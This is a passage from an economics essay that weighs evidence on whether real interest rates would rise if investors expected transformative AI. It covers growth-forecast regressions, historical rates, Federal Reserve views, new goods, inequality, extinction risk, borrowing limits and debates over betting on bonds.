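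US data also contain clear exceptions. At the end of 1999 the ten-year real yield was above 4%, and growth over the next decade averaged a little under 2%. At the end of 2012 the yield was below zero, and growth over the next decade averaged a little over 2%. These exceptions don't refute the theory, because actual growth can be a poor guide to what investors expected. Investors in 1999, for example, could not foresee the financial crisis of 2008.

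### Growth forecasts from dozens of countries

The second comparison uses expectations themselves. Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters, supplied ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. Chow and colleagues had yields on inflation-linked bonds for 14 countries. For the larger group, they subtracted expected inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds. They then fitted the line

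r = a + k × E(g)

where E(g) is expected growth and k is the slope. If the Ramsey rule holds and nothing else moves growth expectations and interest rates together, k equals η.

The slope is 0.60 for expected GDP growth and 0.65 for expected consumption growth with inflation-linked bonds, and 0.19 for both with ordinary bonds. Chow and colleagues trust changes over time more, because they cannot measure the level of each country's real rate precisely. The table shows how many percentage points the real rate changed when expected growth rose by one point. R² is the share of the variation in rate changes that growth forecasts account for. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for GDP and the second for consumption.

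| Change measured over | Bonds | Slope for GDP growth | Slope for consumption growth | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive surveys | Inflation-linked | 0.99 | 0.50 | 389; 370 | 0.06; 0.02 |
| Consecutive surveys | Ordinary | 0.42 | 0.23 | 1,945; 1,636 | 0.01; 0.01 |
| Two years | Inflation-linked | 0.41 | 0.44 | 293; 284 | 0.03; 0.05 |
| Two years | Ordinary | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1,546; 1,326 | 0.01; 0.02 |
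| Five years | Inflation-linked | 0.40 | 0.63 | 183; 183 | 0.03; 0.10 |
| Five years | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1,009; 890 | 0.04; 0.08 |

All twelve slopes are positive, and eleven are statistically significant at the 5% level. They average 0.53, so the real rate rises by about half a percentage point when forecasters expect one more point of growth. Taken literally, this means an η of 0.53, about half the value in the calibration and far below what the mortgage study implies. The true slope may be higher, because the regression will underestimate how strongly rates respond if the survey is only a rough measure of what investors expect.

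A lower η only moderately reduces the calibrated effect of TAI on the 30-year yield, because that effect depends mainly on the arrival probability. Even the lowest slope in the table would leave about half of the effect.

The low R² values are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer growth expectations from yields. Growth forecasts account for only 1% to 10% of the variation in rate changes. In the regressions on levels, R² is 0.21 for GDP and 0.27 for consumption with inflation-linked bonds, but only 0.01 with ordinary bonds. An ordinary rise or fall in real rates is therefore very weak evidence about expected growth.

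The large samples also contain less evidence than their size suggests. Chow and colleagues' standard errors allow for correlation over time, but forecasters cut their growth forecasts for many countries at once in 2008 and 2020, so a thousand observations contain far fewer separate events. Chow and colleagues also left out cases in which expected GDP growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, or the real rate by more than three points. They report that the slopes stay positive, and mostly significant, when they include these cases.

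### Subtracting the risk of default

Some of the governments in the sample might not repay their debts, and investors demand a higher yield from them for that reason alone. To remove this part of the yield, Chow and colleagues used the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a bondholder against default, which they had for 62 countries. They estimated the probability of default over T years as

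P = 1 − exp(−S × T / (1 − R))

where S is the yearly price of the insurance and R is the share of the money that bondholders recover after a default, which they assumed to be 60%.

If the insurance costs 2% a year, the probability of default over ten years is 39%, or about 4.9% a year. They subtract this 4.9% from the bond's yield, which is too much. A bondholder who recovers 60% loses only 40% of her money in a default, so she needs about 2% a year as compensation, which is the price of the insurance.

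This mistake could make the link between growth and rates look stronger than it is. When a country gets into trouble, forecasters lower their growth forecasts and insurance becomes more expensive. Subtracting too much then lowers the estimated safe rate just as expected growth falls. Chow and colleagues report that the slopes remain positive and significant when they subtract only the price of the insurance, so the mistake does not explain why the slopes are positive, though it may affect their size. It matters little for countries such as Germany, whose debt is cheap to insure.

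### The missing causal test

A positive correlation between expected growth and real interest rates doesn't prove that expected growth raises rates. When a recession threatens, forecasters lower their growth forecasts and worried investors buy safe bonds, which pushes yields down even if nobody has changed their plans for the next decade.

Chow and colleagues meant to address this problem with patents. A 2017 study by Leonid Kogan and others valued individual patents by how much the owner's share price rose when the patent office granted them. A cluster of unexpectedly valuable patents is good news about future growth that has little to do with recessions or government debt. If real yields rose after such news, higher growth expectations would be the likely cause.

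The patent test was still unfinished in the 2023 draft. The abstract of the retitled paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), still claims that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates, but it bases this on cross-country data and does not mention patents. Andrews and Farboodi's description of the June 2026 version refers only to correlations. There is no sign that the patent test has been completed, and without it the causal claim goes further than the evidence.

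### Longer histories

Studies with data from before inflation-linked bonds existed mostly find a weaker link between growth and real rates. James Hamilton and three co-authors examined long-run data for many countries and found little support for the idea that long-run growth is the main influence on the real rate, according to Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015). In most countries, real rates were higher before the First World War than since, and they were far below zero during the two world wars.

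Lunsford and West (2019) estimated long-run correlations between the safe real rate in the US and variables that might drive it. The rate moved with the age structure of the population as theory predicts, but they did not find the expected positive correlation with productivity growth. Claudio Borio and others (2022), using data for 19 countries since 1870, found that the expected relationships appear in some periods, especially the last 30 years, but disappear over the whole sample. Chow and colleagues' results may therefore not hold over longer periods, because nearly all of their data come from those 30 years.

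Paul Schmelzing's series of government borrowing costs goes back to the Middle Ages and shows real rates falling for centuries. Over the same period, growth in output per person in the leading economies rose from almost nothing to between 1% and 2% a year. With an η of 1, this should have raised the real rate by between one and two percentage points. This is a difficult case for the argument because TAI is defined by comparison with the industrial revolution. However, growth picked up over several generations, and someone lending money in 1780 had little reason to expect it.

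In *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Tyler Cowen also points to the long decline in real returns, noting that it includes periods of high productivity such as the 1920s. He adds that owners of capital capture little of the gain from fundamental inventions, and gives Gutenberg as an example. This second point is a good objection to the claim that AI will raise interest rates by making capital more profitable, but it does not affect the consumption-smoothing argument, which is strongest when the gains reach everyone.

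Chow and colleagues reply that these studies measure real rates badly. Before inflation-linked bonds existed, researchers had to estimate expected inflation, and most projected it from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7% and falling quickly. A simple projection would have given a similar figure for the next year, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The projection would therefore have understated the real rate by about one point. With a slope of 0.53, this error is about as large as the effect of two points of growth.

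They also suspect that falling default risk explains part of Schmelzing's decline. His rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt that governments would repay. People may also have become more patient over the centuries, which would lower ρ.

The reply is convincing for comparisons between individual years, but less so for averages over decades, in which projections that are too high in some years partly offset those that are too low in others. Better measurement also doesn't always produce a strong link. Chow and colleagues' own regression on the level of ordinary yields uses forecasts instead of past inflation, but has a slope of only 0.19 and an R² of 0.01.

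### Ageing, open capital markets and 30% growth

Over the past few decades, growth expectations and real rates fell together in rich countries, while populations aged, retirements lengthened and capital began to move more freely between countries. Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, attribute about one percentage point of the fall in real rates to expectations of slower growth, and 0.9 points to demographic change. In a regression that includes only growth, the estimated effect of growth would include much of the effect of ageing. Comparing five-year changes instead of levels reduces this problem but does not remove it, since populations also age over five years.

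Open capital markets may instead make the measured link too weak. When one country's prospects improve, foreigners lend to it, so its interest rate may not rise much above rates elsewhere. If TAI raised growth in every country at once, no country with unchanged prospects would be left to lend. The response of world rates to world growth could therefore be larger than the slopes in the table.

None of the data come close to growth of 30% a year. If the relationship is extended in a straight line from 2% to 30% growth, the real rate rises by about 6 percentage points with the lowest slope in the table and about 28 with the highest, but the relationship may not stay linear that far beyond the data.

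Chow and colleagues argue that a shock as large as TAI would outweigh ageing and every other influence. That is plausible if everyone is certain that growth of 30% is coming, but much less so for effects of one to three percentage points, like those in most of their calibration. The US ten-year real yield fell by almost five points between 1999 and 2012 without any comparable fall in growth expectations. Other influences of that size could easily hide the effect of TAI.

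### China and South Korea

China's economy grew by almost 10% a year for about three decades after 1980. With an η of 1 and a ρ of 1%, the Ramsey rule predicts a real interest rate of around 10% for growth that fast, yet Chinese savers often earned close to nothing after inflation in the 2000s.

The Chinese government capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits until 2015 and made it hard for households to invest abroad. The deposit rate was therefore a policy decision and is weak evidence of how willing people were to save. In South Korea, the government controlled the main banks and their lending rates during much of its period of rapid growth. Firms that could not get a bank loan borrowed on an informal market at far higher rates. Those rates look more like what the theory predicts, but they also included a large premium for default risk, and the controls pushed them up by making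 other credit scarce.

Price controls do not explain why Chinese households saved more than a quarter of their disposable income around 2010. If they expected their incomes to keep growing quickly, consumption smoothing gave them little reason to save at a real rate near zero. But many had poor pensions and health insurance, and others were saving to buy a home because mortgages were hard to get. They may also have doubted that the boom would last. Whatever the reason, it outweighed the effect of expected growth on saving.

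### Federal Reserve officials on AI and the neutral rate

In 2026, several officials at the US Federal Reserve said that faster growth from AI could raise the neutral rate, another name for the natural rate. Barr (2026), a Federal Reserve governor, argued in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that AI would raise this rate because firms would need capital to invest in the technology. He added that households might also save less because they expected higher wages, which is consumption smoothing. He had already raised his estimate of the neutral rate "modestly" in 2025 because of higher productivity. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, had linked productivity gains to higher rates in a speech on 6 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026).

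The gains Barr considered are small compared with those expected from TAI. He cited an estimate that AI could add between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. At Chow and colleagues' average slope, that would raise the real rate by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Barr also noted that AI might only make up for the fading effects of earlier inventions, in which case growth would not speed up.

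Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, attached numbers to three scenarios in a speech in March.

| Long-run productivity growth | Long-run policy rate | Policy rate minus 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| About 2.25% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Noticeably above 2.25% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

Between the first two scenarios, the rate rises by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points for each additional percentage point of productivity growth. This is close to Chow and colleagues' average slope but doesn't confirm it, because Paulson took the rates from past and current projections by Federal Reserve officials to illustrate her point.

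Others at the Federal Reserve disagree about the direction. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, and former governor Stephen Miran expect AI to expand what the economy can produce so quickly that the Fed can keep real rates lower for some time without causing inflation. This requires spending to lag behind output. If households expect to be richer and start spending at once, as consumption smoothing implies, the Fed has less room to keep rates low.

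The late 1990s offer evidence for both sides. Paulson recalls that the Federal Reserve kept expecting to raise rates as growth surged, but held them steady because inflation did not appear. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) notes that output per hour grew by 3.6% a year during that boom, up from an earlier trend of 1.7%, and argues that real rates would be higher now if a similar boom were coming.

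Private forecasters do not seem to connect growth and interest rates as closely as the theory does. Paulson found that their forecasts of productivity growth over the next ten years differ widely, while their forecasts of long-run interest rates are at least as close together as they were in 2012. Earlier, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?*, private forecasters lowered their long-run growth forecasts without changing their projections of the real short-term rate. If bond investors think the same way, news about AI and growth might not affect yields until households begin to save less or borrow more.

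## When growth would not lower the value of an extra dollar

Expected growth raises interest rates only if people who become richer gain less from an extra dollar. The value of an extra dollar might not fall if AI brings expensive new things to buy, if people care only about how they compare with others, or if a few people get rich while most savers lose their wages.

### New goods

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is horses. Each extra horse adds less to people's wellbeing than the last, and no number of horses would give them the life of a middle-class American today. Someone there with a thousand horses has little use for more money, but would have more use for it if antibiotics went on sale.

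To see the effect on interest rates, suppose that households today can buy only ordinary goods, x, and that their utility is ln x, so η is 1. Aligned TAI then brings treatments that extend healthy life, y, and utility becomes

U = ln x + b ln y

where b measures how much people value the treatments. A household divides its money so that the last dollar adds as much utility on one good as on the other. It therefore spends a fraction 1/(1 + b) on ordinary goods, and an extra dollar is worth 1/x, where x is the amount it spends on them. If the household becomes fourteen times richer but spends all the extra money on treatments, a dollar is worth exactly as much to it as today.

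The table shows how this affects interest rates if ρ is 1% and the treatments account for a fixed share of spending starting in the year TAI arrives. The last column uses the 2023 arrival probabilities and a 15% chance that TAI is unaligned.

| Share of spending on new treatments | Ten-year rate if 30% growth is certain | TAI effect on the 30-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 3.0 |
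| 50% | 22.5% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 11.8% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 4.3% | 0.3 |

New goods would have to take about nine-tenths of all spending to cancel the effect of growth on the 30-year yield. The price of life-extending treatments therefore matters as much as their benefits. An extra dollar would keep its value only if people could always buy more years of life, and those years stayed expensive. A cheap pill that added 50 healthy years would leave people with most of their money, so growth would still lower the value of an extra dollar.

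Trammell's own model has many goods instead of two. People spread their spending evenly over all available products, and the value of an extra dollar depends on how much they consume of each one. If the range of products grows by n a year, the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + η(g − n)

When the range of products grows as fast as consumption, people consume more products without consuming more of each, so the real interest rate is just ρ, the rate of pure time preference.

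New products may explain why people seem to have a high η when choosing between risky and safe investments but a low one when deciding how much to save. According to the abstract of Trammell's paper in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), people can save a lot even if extra consumption quickly loses its value within any one year, because new products will make money more useful later. For example, suppose η is 3, consumption grows by 2% a year and the range of products grows by 1.33% a year. The interest rate is then ρ + 2%, and an economist who ignored new products would conclude that η is 1.

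One reply to this objection is that estimates of η based on saving and interest rates already include some of this effect, because they come from economies that were introducing new products. In the same example, if TAI raised growth to 30% and the range of products grew by 20%, the ratio between the two would stay the same, and the rate would be ρ + 30%, just as in the simple model with an η of 1. New goods weaken the argument only if they make up a larger part of growth after TAI than they do now. That could happen if AI is better at curing ageing than at producing more cars and houses, but history gives little reason to expect new goods to account for nearly all of the gains. Expected growth and real rates have tended to rise together, if only weakly, which would be surprising if new products had always kept the value of an extra dollar constant.

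In the January 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, Nicholas Decker notes that televisions have become better as well as cheaper. He argues more broadly that if AI improved the quality of goods without changing their prices, a dollar would buy more wellbeing later. People would then save more, so falling interest rates could be a sign that TAI is coming.

This doesn't follow for every improvement in quality. Suppose all goods double in quality at the same price, and each new good is worth two old ones. A dollar then buys twice as much, but people already have twice as much. If η is 1, the two effects cancel out. If η is 2, an extra unit of the old quality is worth a quarter of what it was before, so an extra dollar, which now buys the equivalent of two, is worth half as much. Decker's conclusion holds if η is below 1 or if the improvement amounts to a new kind of good. Trammell similarly distinguishes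 a bigger loaf of bread, which people could have matched by buying two small ones, from products that do something no earlier product did.

Products of this second kind also make growth hard to measure. Economists can try to value a new product by asking how much extra income would make up for not having it, but Trammell argues that for someone who can otherwise buy only horses, there may be no such amount. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP may be a poor guide to technological progress. Anson Ho summarises the essay as showing that technology could in principle advance many times faster without much change in GDP growth. AI that sped up technology in this way could transform people's lives without meeting Chow and colleagues' definition of aligned TAI, and interest rates might not rise beforehand.

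### Comparing ourselves with others

Chow and colleagues consider an extreme case in which people care only about the difference between their own consumption and the average. Suppose everyone consumes 100 units today and will consume 1,379 after a decade of 30% annual growth. Ten extra units would put a person ten units above the average at either date, so shared growth gives her no reason to save less.

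The case has to be very extreme, though, for growth not to lower the value of an extra unit. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of the difference between her consumption and 90% of average consumption. That difference is 10 units today and 138 after the boom, so the value of an extra unit still falls to about a fourteenth of its current level, exactly as it would if she ignored her neighbours.

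The result also depends on how people measure their standing. If they care about the ratio of their consumption to the average, ten extra units put someone 10% ahead of it today but only 0.7% ahead after the boom. When everyone's consumption grows together, the interest rate is then ρ + g for any η. This is the same rate as in the 2023 calibration, even though people care only about their standing.

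Habits work differently when they come from a person's own past. Suppose her utility depends on her consumption minus half of what she consumed last year. If she consumes 100 units today after growth of 2%, that difference is 51 units. After ten years of 30% growth, she consumes 1,379 units and the difference is 848, so an extra unit is worth much less to her. If she had jumped straight from 100 to 1,379 units, the difference would be 1,329. Trammell similarly argues that people who expect to acquire expensive tastes will value money more than they would after a sudden windfall. Habits of this kind slow the fall in the value of a dollar but don't stop it, because last year's consumption lags behind this year's when growth is fast. Chow and colleagues cite several studies in which the interest rate still rises with growth under such habits.

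### Unequal gains and lost wages

Many people might save more because they expect TAI to take their jobs. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by PIMCO, a large bond fund manager, suggests that such precautionary saving could lower real rates in the medium term even if AI eventually raises growth.

Fear of losing wages matters most before the boom. A worker with a 10% chance of losing half her consumption next year is willing to save at a real rate as low as -6.7% if her consumption would otherwise grow by 2%, as in the earlier disaster example. If it would otherwise grow by 30%, she wants at least 13.2%. A few years of layoffs before any rapid growth could therefore push rates down, even if everyone expected to be rich eventually.

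Chow and colleagues include personal income risk in one version of their model, where the rate is

r = ρ + ηg − κ

Here κ is the effect of income risk on the person who most wants to save. They conclude that growth still raises the rate one for one when η is 1. But this assumes κ stays constant, and AI could raise both g and κ.

In a comment on the original post by Halperin and colleagues, an interest rate trader at a large hedge fund says he expects most of the gains to go to a small group of rich people. He argues that this would lower interest rates because the rich save a large share of their income. That could well happen once they have the money, but before then, people who expect to become far richer have a reason to save less, even if they are already rich.

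Chow and colleagues reply that the winners would dominate a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. This is correct if everyone can borrow freely. Suppose workers consume 60 units today and owners of capital consume 40. In ten years the economy will produce 1,379 units, but workers will earn only 30 of them. With η at 1 and ρ at 1%, the ten-year interest rate is 31% a year, the same as if everyone shared the gains equally. That rate requires workers to cut their consumption today from 60 units to about 33 and lend the rest to the owners, who must repay 418 units in ten years. If the owners cannot borrow, workers have nobody to lend to, and the rate has to fall to -5.8% a year before they stop trying to save.

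Real markets are somewhere between these extremes, so we can also test the weighted average. Suppose winners expect 30% growth after aligned TAI, while losers expect to consume half as much as they would have without it. Both groups believe the 2023 arrival probabilities and the 15% chance that TAI is unaligned. Winners would pay 18 units for a bond that promises 100 units in 30 years, and losers would pay 63, compared with 43 if TAI were impossible.

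If we average these prices weighted by wealth, the prospect of TAI raises the yield only if the winners own more than about 43% of all wealth. In the US, the richest tenth of households own about two-thirds of wealth and the richest 1% own a little under a third. The 30-year yield therefore rises by about one percentage point, instead of three, if the richest tenth are the winners, and falls by about 0.4 points if only the richest 1% win. The average is crude, but it shows that the reply depends on the winners already being rich, since founders who will make their fortunes later have few bonds to sell today.

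Workers who fear for their wages might buy AI shares instead of bonds. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models investors who buy AI shares because those shares pay off when AI displaces their consumption. AI agents wrote everything in the paper except its preface, so the model deserves extra caution, but the mechanism is plausible. If anxious savers buy AI shares, their extra saving may do little to lower bond yields directly.

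Chow and colleagues don't explain why growth of 30% a year would have to benefit nearly everybody, but after a decade of it, compensating the losers would be cheap. In the example with workers and owners, topping up workers' wages to their original 60 units would take only 2.2% of output. Chen likewise finds that the case for government transfers becomes compelling when growth is fast enough. But workers who aren't sure governments will compensate them still have a reason to save.

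### What extinction alone would do to rates

None of these objections affects the extinction half of the argument. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to buy new goods, compare themselves with others or live on their savings.

To see how much extinction contributes, suppose that aligned TAI leaves an extra dollar as valuable as it would be under ordinary growth of 1.8%. Then only unaligned TAI lowers the price of a bond. If TAI has a 15% chance of being unaligned, the 2023 probabilities imply a 9.5% chance of extinction within 30 years. This adds 0.3 percentage points to the 30-year yield, about a ninth of the original effect.

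| Unaligned share | TAI effect from growth and extinction, 2023 dates (points) | From extinction only, 2023 dates (points) | From extinction only, 50% chance of TAI in ten years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 15% | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 |

Without the growth half, the effect depends mostly on the unaligned share, which hardly mattered in the original calibration. If the share is 15%, expecting TAI can raise the 30-year yield by at most 0.6 points, however soon people expect it, because the bond keeps its value in at least 85% of futures. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from human-level AI at 10%.

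Expecting TAI could even lower real interest rates overall. If new goods made an extra dollar after aligned TAI as valuable as it is today, the 2023 probabilities would lower the 30-year yield by 0.9 percentage points, despite the risk of extinction. The yield would fall because, without TAI, ordinary growth would have made an extra dollar worth about 40% less by then. If every saver expected aligned TAI to halve her consumption compared with a future without TAI, the yield would fall by 1.3 points.

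An extinction effect of 0.3 points would be very hard to detect in market data. The 30-year US real rate rose by two points in 2022, a rise that Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

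## Borrowing limits and disagreement among investors

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as a single household, so it leaves out disagreement among investors and limits on borrowing. With many households, the interest rate depends on which of them can act on their expectations.

### Who sets the rate when some people cannot borrow

In the earlier example, where workers expect lower wages and owners of capital expect a boom, the ten-year rate falls from 31% to -5.8% a year when the owners cannot borrow. They would like to borrow at that rate, but because they can't, their demand does not affect it. The rate depends only on the Euler equation of the marginal saver, the person most eager to save.

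The formula with personal income risk, r = ρ + ηg − κ, comes from a 2015 result by Iván Werning. In the version Chow and colleagues use, nobody can borrow, so everyone consumes exactly what they earn. People also face uninsurable risks to their own income, such as losing a job, and these risks do not depend on how the economy is doing.

Growth keeps its full effect on the interest rate because it multiplies the marginal saver's income by the same factor whether she is lucky or unlucky, so it doesn't change her personal risk. Let x be the factor by which her income grows next year, divided by the factor by which the economy grows. Then κ is the logarithm of the average of x^(−η). If she has a 10% chance of falling a fifth behind the rest of the economy, and η is 1, the average is 0.9 + 0.1/0.8 = 1.025, so κ is 2.5%. The interest rate is then 0.5% instead of 3.0% when the economy grows by 2%,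 and 28% instead of 31% when it grows by 30%.

This depends on growth raising the incomes of the unlucky as much as everyone else's. Adrien Auclert, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub drop that assumption in a 2018 paper. Suppose the marginal saver's income rises by ε percent whenever the economy's rises by 1%. Her Euler equation then gives

r = ρ + ηεg − κ

If η is 1 and her income rises only half as fast as the economy's, an extra percentage point of growth raises the rate by half a point. The full formula allows ε to differ between this year and next, because someone with a secure job today may lose it by then. If a boom mostly helps people in the position she fears, she also has less reason to save as a precaution, which raises the rate further.

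Chow and colleagues print this formula with growth divided by the saver's elasticity, ε, instead of multiplied by it. That can't be right, because the rate would then respond less when her income follows the economy more closely. They conclude that higher future consumption "unambiguously increases the real rate". This is true if ε is positive, but the person most eager to save may be a worker who expects AI to cut her wages while output grows. Her ε is negative, so faster growth lowers the rate.

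### Believers and sceptics

Investors also disagree about when TAI will arrive. Suppose everyone can trade freely and has log utility, which means that η is 1. A household with log utility spends the same fraction of its wealth each year whatever growth it expects. It divides the rest among claims on different possible futures in proportion to how likely it thinks they are, as if it were betting in a pool. The price of a claim therefore reflects the average probability that people assign to that future, weighted by their wealth. A safe bond is a bundle of such claims, one for each future, so its price is

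P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two groups' shares of wealth, and P₁ and P₂ are the prices the bond would have if everyone shared the first or the second group's beliefs.

Let believers own 5% of wealth and think TAI has a 20% chance of arriving each year. Sceptics own the other 95% and put the chance at 0.5%. Both expect TAI to be aligned and to make people so rich that a bond payment is worth almost nothing afterwards. Relative to its price without TAI, a 30-year bond is then worth

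0.05 × 0.80³⁰ + 0.95 × 0.995³⁰ = 0.817

This adds 0.7 percentage points to the yield. The wealth-weighted average probability of TAI arriving is 1.5% a year, and if every investor held that average belief, the yield would rise by 1.5 points. If TAI brought 30% growth instead of near-instant abundance, the two increases would be 0.6 and 1.3 points.

| Maturity | Bond's value to believers (% of price without TAI) | Bond's value to sceptics (%) | Market price (%) | TAI effect on the yield (points) |
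|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 11 | 95 | 91 | 1.0 |
| 30 years | 0.1 | 86 | 82 | 0.7 |

The one-year yield reflects the average belief, but longer yields move towards the sceptics' belief. Believers consider the 30-year bond almost worthless, but however convinced they become, they can't value it at less than zero. So with 5% of the wealth, they can lower its price by at most 5%, which adds less than 0.2 points a year over 30 years. The other half a point comes from the sceptics' own 0.5%. In Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates, the lowest rate likewise counts most in the distant future.

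Losses have a similar effect. Believers sell claims that pay if TAI doesn't arrive and buy claims that pay if it does, so every year without TAI makes them poorer. After ten years without it, their share of wealth has fallen from 5% to 0.6%. Long bonds pay in the futures where ordinary life continues, and in those futures most of the wealth will belong to investors who expected it to continue.

Long-term yields can therefore stay low even if a minority of investors are almost certain that TAI is near. Suppose some investors were certain that TAI would arrive within 30 years and everyone else were certain that it would not. The first group would need to hold about 58% of wealth to raise the 30-year yield by three percentage points, the increase in the 2023 calibration.

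The weights in the price formula are shares of consumption, which equal shares of wealth only if everyone spends at the same rate. Someone who expects a 20% chance of extinction every year has little reason to keep her wealth. With log utility and a ρ of 1%, she wants to spend about 21% of it this year, while a sceptic wants to spend 1.5%. If believers, who are 5% of investors and own 5% of wealth, can borrow against everything they will ever earn, they account for 42% of this year's consumption. With these weights, the 30-year yield rises by 2.4 points instead of 0.7.

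That much borrowing is unrealistic. At the other extreme, suppose nobody can borrow or sell bonds they do not own. Believers then stop affecting the price, and the sceptics, who are now the marginal savers, set the 30-year yield about 0.5 points higher than it would be without TAI. This holds whether the two groups expect growth or extinction. Real believers are somewhere in between. They can sell the bonds they already own and perhaps take out a larger mortgage, but no bank will lend them several decades of income.

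### Whether a believer can profit from a bet

Investors who think a price is wrong can usually bet against it, and their bets move the price. Chow and colleagues expect such bets to move interest rates even if ordinary savers never think about AI. They cite a 2022 model by Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron in which consumers are short-sighted but financial markets are forward-looking.

Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, objects that people who expect TAI have nothing to gain from betting on higher interest rates. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that TAI will either kill people or make them extremely rich, so money paid out afterward would have little or no value to them. For the bet to pay off sooner, interest rates would have to rise before TAI arrives, and he sees no reason for that to happen unless a great many people save less.

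Jakob illustrates this with a machine that will pay $100 the day after TAI arrives. Whoever owns the machine on the last day gets nothing of value from it, so nobody should pay for it the day before, or any earlier day, unless they hope to sell it to a greater fool. He thinks a sensible believer would just spend a bit more, and even the richest investors cannot usefully spend enough to affect a world with at least $500 trillion of assets. He estimates that tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save to move interest rates. Rates would then be more like a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in America and Europe than a forecast by the best-informed investors.

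A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, makes the related point that clients pay analysts to find out which shares will do well, but nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% to help them decide whether to spend their money now.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had addressed part of this objection in their original post, arguing that a trader profits if other investors come to expect TAI before it arrives. The simplest bet is to short government bonds, which means borrowing and selling them, then buying them back later, at a lower price if rates have risen. They estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of a fund of long inflation-linked bonds by 60%, and that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the US Treasury market. The 60% is too high,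 because bond prices fall more slowly as yields rise. A 20-year bond with a single payment loses about 44% when its yield goes from 1.6% to 4.6%, which is still a large profit for the short seller.

Chow and colleagues concede that the bet fails if unaligned AI kills everyone before investors have noticed anything. They think anyone who refuses to bet for this reason must believe both that AI will take off very suddenly and that investors are very slow to learn.

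In a comment on Jakob's post, Caleb Maresca objected to the argument about the last day by reasoning backward from it. If consumers will start spending more one day before TAI, investors should short bonds two days before. Other investors, knowing this, should do so three days before, and so on back to the present. Jakob replied that this reasoning fails if profits are worth almost nothing by the time investors receive them. Maresca thought they might still be worth something, since even a trillionaire may want the status or political power that comes from being richer than others. Jakob answered that if money keeps its value after TAI, people have no reason to save less beforehand, and the original argument fails.

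Joel Becker, another commenter, replied that if you are convinced TAI is coming, you should expect others to become convinced too, and that you can try to persuade them after placing your bet.

The value of the bet depends on whether the market comes to share the believer's view before TAI arrives. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that it does. A believer who gives TAI a 3% chance of arriving each year will collect her winnings before TAI about three times out of four. One who gives it a 20% chance will do so only about one time in three. Investors with shorter timelines therefore have less reason to bet, while an efficient market needs them to have more. But if TAI arrives first, a losing position hardly hurts her either, so even the second believer may want to make the bet. Her main worry is a long wait in which neither happens. She may run out of money to keep the position open,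 and some other investors will see every rise in yields as a chance to buy cheap bonds.

Jakob's argument is weaker against borrowing. A believer who takes out a 30-year loan at a low fixed rate and spends the money now has already gained, and she loses nothing if other investors never come to share her view. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists who expect TAI soon should do this to pay for work on AI safety. In a comment on Jakob's post, Carl Shulman says he knows many investors with short timelines. He says they like cheap 30-year mortgages but mostly bet on AI shares because the returns are better.

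Shorting bonds is no substitute for a loan because it gives the investor nothing extra to spend. Her broker normally keeps the money from the sale as security and asks for more on top, so she gains only if the price falls. Much of this dispute therefore depends on borrowing limits. If investors who expect transformative AI could borrow freely, their attempts to spend more would push rates up even if other investors disagreed with them. Since they can't, they have to bet on bond prices, and they profit only if other investors change their minds in time. That is plausible if AI transforms one industry after another over a decade, but much less so if it goes from useful to transformative within a few months.

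The figure of tens of millions of people is less convincing, because the interest rate depends on how much wealth people hold, not how many of them there are. Total spending does not have to rise either. As in the earlier example of the bigger harvest, news that reaches everyone can raise rates without any trades. But Jakob is right that a few well-informed investors are not enough.

### Competing to own AI labour

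In all these cases, people who expect TAI want to save less. But Maresca finds in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that they may save far more, and that interest rates rise even further.

When TAI arrives in his model, growth jumps as it does in the 2023 calibration, but nobody dies, and AI takes over all human work. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. A household with capital k, when the average household has K, receives AI labour in proportion to

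(k/K)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour, and the model is close to the original argument's model without the risk of extinction. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer on the day TAI arrives gets 10% more AI labour. If λ is 2, it gets 21% more.

The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so households compete for shares of it. Growth makes an extra dollar less valuable, but it doesn't make this competition less important, because with log utility, consuming 1% more adds the same amount to your wellbeing however rich you are. At Maresca's discount rate, consuming 1% more in every year after TAI is worth as much as multiplying one year's consumption by 2.7.

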